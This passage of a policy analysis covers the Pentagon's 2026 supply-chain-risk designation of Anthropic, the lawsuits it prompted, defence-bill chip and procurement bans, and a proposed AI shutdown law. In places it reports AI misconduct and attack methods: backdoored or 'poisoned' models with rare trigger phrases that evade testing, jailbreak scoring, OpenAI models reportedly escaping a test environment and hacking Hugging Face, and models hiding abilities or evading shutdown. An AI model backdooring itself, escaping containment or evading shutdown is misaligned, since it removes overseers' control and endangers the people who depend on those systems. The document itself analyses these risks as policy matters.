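A new agency, with CAISI as its technical core, would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. It could then order a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless the agency issued a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result. Rasser argues that 72 hours is realistic because the agency would already have tested the model before release and would only need to check one claim against those test results.

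Such a scale would not have settled the argument over Fable by itself, because Anthropic would have put Amazon's finding in the first row and Sacks would have put it in the third or fourth. It would have helped if someone other than Anthropic, its investor or the White House had decided which row applied. CAISI is not yet equipped to do that. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and its leaders can be dismissed at will by the commerce secretary, who signed the letter to Anthropic.

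Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on ease of discovery, because Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a shared scale, the company and the government would at least have been arguing about the same things, although developers who write the scale have an interest in keeping the scores low.

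Both Anthropic and its critics accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let the President restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Rasser also wants allied governments to recognise each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten members of an international network of testing institutes. That would give allies some warning of a restriction and some role in producing the evidence for it, neither of which they had in June.

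## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026, the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation is not an export control, so Anthropic could still sell its Claude models to customers abroad. The June order was the government's second move against the company that year, and the designation remained in place after that order ended.

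A large buyer can reduce a developer's revenue by much more than the buyer itself spends. The Pentagon's main agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the Pentagon can also bar its contractors from using certain products in their work for it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits.

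### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later moved to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Both exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means to enforce them.

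In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have settled his concern about surveillance.

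The Pentagon held that the military, acting within the law, decides how to fight, and that a supplier should have no say. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

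### The February posts and the March letters

On 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

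On 4 March, Anthropic received two formal letters dated 3 March, each issued under a different procurement statute. They covered all of Anthropic's products, but only in Pentagon procurement, and did not repeat the ban on all commercial activity. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls the designation the first of its kind for an American company.

Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that ban, but he never withdrew it. Contractors still had a practical reason to obey, because the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires and could enforce the ban by quietly giving the next contract to another company.

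### Two procurement statutes

The Pentagon relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from a 2010 defence bill, and section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They overlap but differ in ways that mattered in court:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of the agency, here also the Secretary of Defense |
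| Risk required | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Other findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the Secretary may postpone in an urgent case |
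| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Contracts covered | Those for national security systems, such as weapons, intelligence and military command | Nearly all Pentagon purchases that include information technology |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

The difference between "an adversary" in section 3252 and "any person" in section 4713 matters for an American company. Only section 3252 requires the government to connect the risk to somebody hostile, although both sections list sabotage and malicious changes as their main examples.

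Section 4713 also gives the Pentagon more options. Officials can refuse to let a contractor hire the designated company, order contractors to exclude it, or decide that a contractor that relies on it is not a "responsible source" for future work, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. A company can challenge the decision by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

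### What a contractor could still do

Suppose a software company in Virginia uses Claude in five ways. It builds Claude into a command system for the Pentagon, and its programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write other parts of that system. It also builds Claude into payroll software for the Pentagon, a records system for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and scheduling software for private hospitals. If its Pentagon contracts contain the standard clauses, the position in March was roughly as follows:

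| Use of Claude | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the command system | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Tool for writing that system | Allowed | Unclear | Barred |
| Part of the Pentagon's payroll software | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Part of the FDA's records system | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Part of the hospitals' software | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

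The government's lawyers agreed in court that section 3252 did not stop a contractor from using Claude Code under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The contract clause under section 4713 is broader because it bans a designated company's products "as part of the performance" of the contract, even if the government never receives them. A&O Shearman warns that an aggressive reading of the clause could cover Claude Code.

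A contractor with that clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it has used a designated product. If it finds that it has, it must report the use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. It can also ask for a waiver.

Neither statute restricted the company's work for the FDA or the hospitals. But in his post, Trump told every agency, including the FDA, to stop using Claude, and some companies reacted to the announcements before any court had ruled. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for an FDA contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

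### The Pentagon's security case

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". He also warned that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto".

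In later declarations, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a redline. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to another supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

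The phone call is a reasonable military concern because an officer who has to ask a company for permission during an operation may lose time even if the answer is yes. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. This is a good argument for buying from another developer, but it is weaker support for the claim that Anthropic might tamper with a system, which is the danger both statutes describe.

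Evidence in the lawsuit rebutted the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. According to that evidence, which the government did not contradict, Anthropic delivers a finished model and can't access, alter or shut it down afterwards. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version before delivering it.

That danger is more plausible because testers can try only a limited number of prompts. A model trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a rare phrase could pass every test that omits the phrase. But the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version, and any developer could hide such a flaw. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models.

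The remaining issue was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. The Pentagon could argue that a developer with strong objections to some military uses has a motive to interfere that other developers lack. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which one would not expect of a saboteur. The government identified no attempt to interfere.

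Officials also acted in other ways that fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the military. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

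The Pentagon might answer that cyber defence is different from combat. Or it might answer that a signed contract would have restored its trust, but that would conflict with its court filing, in which it said it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes provide for different kinds of review. The California case covered the section 3252 designation and both social media posts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three while the case continued. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and broken administrative law. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

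On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because she found no material facts in dispute. She held that Congress was concerned in section 3252 with covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that a supplier "does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The Secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any.

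One such measure was to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon replied that its ordinary procurement powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This could be a serious point, because the Pentagon often gets AI models through other companies. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it, and that ordinary procurement rules also seem to cover risky subcontractors.

The order of events also counted against the government, because Michael completed his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

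The judge held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting, because nobody had shown an emergency. The case for a hearing is strong because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the Pentagon acted on it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

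### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026).

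At the argument on 19 May, two of the judges seemed to accept that unpredictable technology could justify the designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision. The black-box argument is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, because it applies equally to the company's competitors.

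The Pentagon had bypassed the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires, and Anthropic argued that the emergency exception did not apply. The Pentagon later reconsidered the designation. Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision by 4 June and filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

After Lin's August ruling, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" that differed in their statutes, scopes and procedures, including the later reconsideration. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the filing. The Pentagon was right that a flaw under section 3252 need not be a flaw under section 4713. But the distinction helps the Pentagon less on the question of motive, because the same officials made both designations on the same day after the same dispute.

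On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk, while Henderson dissented. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, as quoted in Clearinghouse's summary of the case.

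Much of the disagreement is about what the word "manipulate" covers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes section 4713 as aimed at "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's words point to different threats. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it wrote "an adversary" in the older law, so it presumably meant to include people who are not enemies of the United States. But a friendly person can still commit sabotage, so those words do not show that refusing a contract term counts as manipulation.

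The ruling may affect other suppliers. For example, a satellite company that refuses to let the military use its images for a certain kind of targeting might now worry about being designated a risk as well as losing a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary and that milder measures would not work, but this requirement offers suppliers little protection if judges readily accept the Pentagon's findings.

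### Punishment for speech or for refusing a contract

The two courts also disagreed about the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

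Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The posts also came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Good evidence supports this conclusion. On 24 February, before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the terms. He did not ask the company to stop criticising the Pentagon. Anthropic had also campaigned on AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it security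 clearances and contracts. Lin answered that the dispute had already reached the press when Hegseth made his threat.

Hegseth may have had a simpler motive: to make Anthropic sign the contract. A deadline and a threat that would be dropped once Anthropic signed look like bargaining. If that was the main reason, the retaliation claim is weaker, but so is the security case, because signing a contract would not make Claude harder to tamper with. Neither statute allows a designation merely to win a negotiation.

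The scope of the measures is the best evidence that they were meant to punish Anthropic. A disagreement over weapons and surveillance doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for hospitals. Those measures came from the February posts, which only Judge Lin was reviewing. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the section 4713 designation, which is narrower and more defensible because it is limited to Pentagon procurement.

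On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch, a suggestive but small sample.

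Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal Lin's August ruling. If the appeals court in California sided with her on retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's decision stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case. For now, the Virginia company can use Claude for the FDA and the hospitals but has to keep it out of the Pentagon's command system and payroll software.

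## The annual defence bill as a source of purchasing bans and chip controls

Section 3252, one of the two procurement powers the Pentagon used against Anthropic, began as part of a defence bill, and ECRA became law as part of another. Every year for more than half a century, Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises defence spending. Because the bill passes so reliably, members attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. The House version for fiscal 2027 authorises roughly $1.15 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

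A separate bill is easy to stop in the Senate, where one member can block quick passage and leaders have little time for a full debate. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A measure in the defence bill avoids that obstacle, but negotiators can drop it when they merge the House and Senate versions, and members then vote on the whole package.

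### Export duties in defence contracts

Many defence contracts contain an export clause, numbered 252.225-7048 in the Pentagon's purchasing rules. It requires the contractor to obey all applicable export laws and to include the same requirement in its subcontracts. Under the clause, nothing in the contract changes those laws, so the clause neither creates nor waives a licence requirement.

Suppose an AI company that supplies the Pentagon receives an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before its foreign employees can use a model, and the company lets them keep using the model without one. BIS could fine the company for breaking the EAR. Under the clause, the Pentagon could separately treat the same conduct as a breach and end the contract without waiting for BIS. Officials could also bar the company from new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years.

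The company might also owe money under the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a request for payment can be false if it conceals a breach that matters to the government's decision to pay. An employee who knows about the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds. But if the model worked as promised, the government would struggle to show a large loss.

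### Bans on Chinese equipment and chips

The main procurement bans from recent defence acts are as follows:

| Provision | What it bans | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889, fiscal 2019 | Federal purchases of telecoms and video equipment from five Chinese companies | 13 August 2019 |
| Section 889, fiscal 2019 | Federal contracts with companies that use such equipment | 13 August 2020 |
| Section 5949, fiscal 2023 | Federal purchases of products containing chips from three Chinese companies | 23 December 2027 |
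| Section 805, fiscal 2024 | Pentagon contracts with companies on the section 1260H list | 30 June 2026 |
| Section 805, fiscal 2024 | Pentagon purchases of those companies' products through others | 30 June 2027 |

Section 889 is in the same act as ECRA. It names Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, and its second ban is unusually broad because it applies to a contractor's whole business. A company that runs its office network on Huawei routers cannot sell payroll software to a federal agency, even if the software never runs on that network. Hegseth tried to go further in his post about Anthropic by forbidding contractors any commercial activity with the company. Section 889 shows that Congress can regulate contractors' private business when it wants to, which makes it harder to read such a power into procurement statutes that do not mention it.

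Huawei sued over section 889, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial. A federal court in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020 and treated the ban as a choice about how the government spends its money.

Section 5949 covers chips from SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors, and from the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Unlike section 889, it doesn't stop a contractor from using these chips in its own offices. Congress gave suppliers five years to prepare because a laptop contains chips from many factories, and its seller may not know who made each one. The ban should reduce the three chipmakers' sales outside China, since a computer maker that wants federal customers may leave their chips out of all its models.

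Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 act requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, including companies that help the military through civilian technology. At first the list mainly damaged the companies' reputations. The fiscal 2024 act added the contracting bans, with an exception for components.

The Pentagon added Tencent to the list in January 2025. By May 2026 the US government had also approved Tencent, along with other companies, to buy H200s. The two decisions don't conflict legally, because the list controls Pentagon purchases and BIS decides on exports, but they are hard to reconcile as policy.

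A company listed under section 1260H can also get a fuller hearing in court than one on BIS's Entity List, because section 1260H is not exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. The drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai challenged their listings and lost in 2025, but only after a judge reviewed the Pentagon's evidence.

### Chinese AI models and the security of American ones

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, a day after the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to start excluding AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems. Contractors may not use such AI in Pentagon work either. A programmer can use a downloaded DeepSeek model to write scheduling software for a private hospital, but not for a military command system.

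Officials can easily apply the ban to DeepSeek's own service by blocking it on a network. The ban is harder to enforce against downloaded weights, which run without any connection to China, or against a model that another developer has built from those weights under a new name.

Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw up physical and cybersecurity standards for its AI suppliers, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to write them into contracts. BIS's 2025 control on model weights set security conditions only for weights stored abroad, and BIS never enforced it. As a customer, the Pentagon can also require protection for weights stored in the United States, where export law barely regulates how developers guard their servers.

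The fiscal 2026 act also bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries from servicing the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft had used engineers in China for this work for nearly a decade, and top Pentagon officials said they hadn't known (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). Congress could again control remote access by setting terms for a supplier, without deciding whether the access was an export.

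### GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from the final act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

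A month after Trump signed the act, BIS put a similar condition into its H200 rule, requiring that exports to China not delay American orders. This gave American buyers some of the priority proposed in the bill, but BIS can remove the condition without asking Congress.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit BIS's freedom much more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, even though the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate version on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators.

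The Senate text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has two categories of chip. BIS would have to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to a Chinese company, including its subsidiaries abroad. It could license other "covered" chips after notifying Congress. The categories would apply to Nvidia's chips roughly as follows:

| Chip | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Refusal | TPP above 21,000 |
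| H200 | Licence after notice to Congress | TPP below 21,000 and density below 21 |
| New data-centre chip as fast as the H200 | Refusal | First marketed after 1 January 2026, TPP above 4,800 |
| H20 | Licence after notice to Congress | Memory bandwidth above 1,400 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Apparently none | Sold for workstations, not data centres |

The H200 would narrowly avoid refusal, because its density is about 19.4 (15,824 ÷ 814 square millimetres) and the limit is 21. Nvidia could not design a new data-centre chip to the same limits, because chips first marketed in 2026 or later are subject to the much lower 2023 thresholds. This rule would end the practice of permitting faster chips for China each time American customers move on to a new generation.

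By limiting memory bandwidth, the bill would close the gap that let Nvidia sell the H20. Its three bandwidth limits match those that, according to the *Financial Times*, Intel gave its Chinese customers in April 2025, when BIS was restricting such chips by letter. The bill would thus put limits from unpublished letters into public law. But it would not cover the millions of workstation cards that Chinese companies have ordered unless BIS decided that Nvidia had designed or marketed them for data centres.

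For a covered chip, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it did so between 10 July and 7 September. It would also have to certify several things, including that the sale would not reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power. That condition takes into account the number of chips as well as the speed of each one. Read strictly, it might rule out any large sale, because every chip China receives slightly reduces that advantage.

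BIS would also have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports, or will support, China's military, intelligence or surveillance services. That would be difficult for some of China's largest companies, including Tencent, which the Pentagon has already placed on its section 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

The Senate text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and make BIS refuse new applications until two weeks after the government gave Congress a strategy for the AI race. If Congress kept those provisions, the companies now approved to buy H200s would have to apply again.

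FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group that favours tough controls on China, argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales have been far smaller, partly because Beijing has blocked them. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to keep a limit for the future than as an account of the January rule's effects so far.

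### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips before export. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to put the main requirements in place, according to Legis1, a legislative news site.

The requirement could be demanding or fairly weak, depending on which methods the department accepts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would allow facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. A buyer who lies about where servers are going can also lie in a statement, and the alleged Supermicro conspirators used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The bill would add most to present enforcement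 if the department insisted on signals from the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A later Nvidia announcement supports Foster's account. According to Faisal, the company said on 30 November that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

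Cost to the government is a weak objection to the Chip Security Act. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million in spending through 2031, which is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. Chipmakers and data centres would pay to install and run the system.

### Remote access

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after less than 14 minutes of debate. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Senate has a companion bill.

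The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, would add remote access to the activities the government can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location and the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Ordinary cloud customers would notice no change until the department made such a determination, although Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as a ban on remote access without a licence.

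Supporters present the bill mainly as a chip measure. It would let BIS regulate a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese developer, a case the November 2026 rule does not seem to cover. Hendrix records that at the December hearing Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed remote access alongside smuggling as a way around export controls.

But the bill's wording is not limited to chips, because software and technology can also be items under ECRA. The bill would therefore give the government a much better legal basis for an order like the one against Fable. The definition doesn't require the foreign person to be abroad, so it could cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Oregon. The bill would also let BIS restrict remote access by letter, by amending the provision on individual notices.

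BIS would have to keep two committees informed about planned regulations on remote access and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. This duty doesn't clearly apply to a letter to one company, so the government could shut down a hosted model again with no more notice to Congress than it gave in June. The affected company could no longer argue that remote access isn't an export.

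### The fiscal 2027 package

The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July 2026 would bar the Pentagon from buying certain non-commercial semiconductors made in China on silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. It also includes an unrelated voting bill. Senate Democrats had voted the week before against starting debate, because of the Iran war and the bill's cost.

That month, Senate leaders put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into a package of agreed amendments. *Tech* (2026), a news item published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that all three faced significant opposition from the technology industry and that the administration had not yet stated its views publicly. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that chip controls should be left out of the bill to avoid harming the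 American industry.

The last approval the sponsors needed was Scott's, which he gave on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to his committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this the first time he had signalled support for the chip bills. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills, but they had not released the final text or held a vote on it.

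Faisal describes the agreed terms:

- The government could not allow sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- A further provision would address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
- Exported chips would need location tracking or inventory monitoring.

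Allies would still have the MATCH Act's 150 days to adopt matching controls, but negotiators softened the bill's terms on servicing. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, instead of facing a ban. That might save some of ASML's business, but it would move the decision from the Dutch government to the American government, which is what the Dutch government objects to most.

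The ban on Blackwell sales also shrank from two years in an earlier version to 18 months. If it started in December 2026, it could expire in June 2028. Since BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop the President from offering the chips to Beijing in trade talks.

### Direct power to shut down models

The three bills in the package restrict chips and the machines that make them. A House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government direct power over models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face.

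A House bill described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to build the technical means to slow or shut down their models and report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power.

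Possible triggers include a model that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June does not clearly match any of these. If the bill had been law and this list were exhaustive, officials would have had trouble using the bill against Fable.

The proposed shutdown law is much better suited to some dangers than export law is. The OpenAI incident began inside a research environment, and an export order would not have stopped the company's American staff from running the models. A shutdown law would apply to everyone, so the government would not have to describe a domestic safety problem as a foreign transfer.

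Its cost threshold could miss capable models that are cheap to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time DeepSeek reported for training V3 would cost about $5.6 million. A shutdown order also could not disable copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

### Statute or executive discretion

Rozenshtein calls for a statute on frontier models, and the H200 decision supports a similar argument for chips, because BIS rewrote its licensing policy to fit what Trump had already announced. If Congress had set the limit, Nvidia, its customers and allied governments would have had more reason to expect the policy to last.

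The administration can reply that chips change faster than laws. The B200 has about seven times the A100's TPP, and BIS has had to keep revising its thresholds. Under the Senate text of AI OVERWATCH, BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after it delivers the AI strategy, and then only after a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee and 30 days' notice to Congress. That is slow if Nvidia finds another specification the limits don't cover. The delay would matter less if the statute set a minimum and BIS could still tighten controls under its existing powers.

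A statutory ban also makes it harder for a President to relax a control in exchange for concessions from Beijing. The sponsors would regard this constraint as the point of the bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as reinforcing Trump's own policy, which may make it easier for him to sign.

Congress's 30 days to block a licence may give it less power than they seem to. FDD Action (2026) points out that Congress has overseen transfers of sensitive technology for decades. The closest model is arms sales, where Congress also gets advance notice. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has been able to block an executive decision only by passing a resolution that the President can veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. In 2019 it voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump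 vetoed the resolutions. Advance notice would still make secret approvals harder and give members time to pressure BIS.

Companies would gain less than Congress. AI OVERWATCH would become part of ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from most judicial review would cover it, and the Remote Access Security Act does not change that exemption. An applicant for an H200 licence could even lose some protection during the temporary freeze, because BIS would have to refuse the application within one business day, whatever evidence the applicant submitted.
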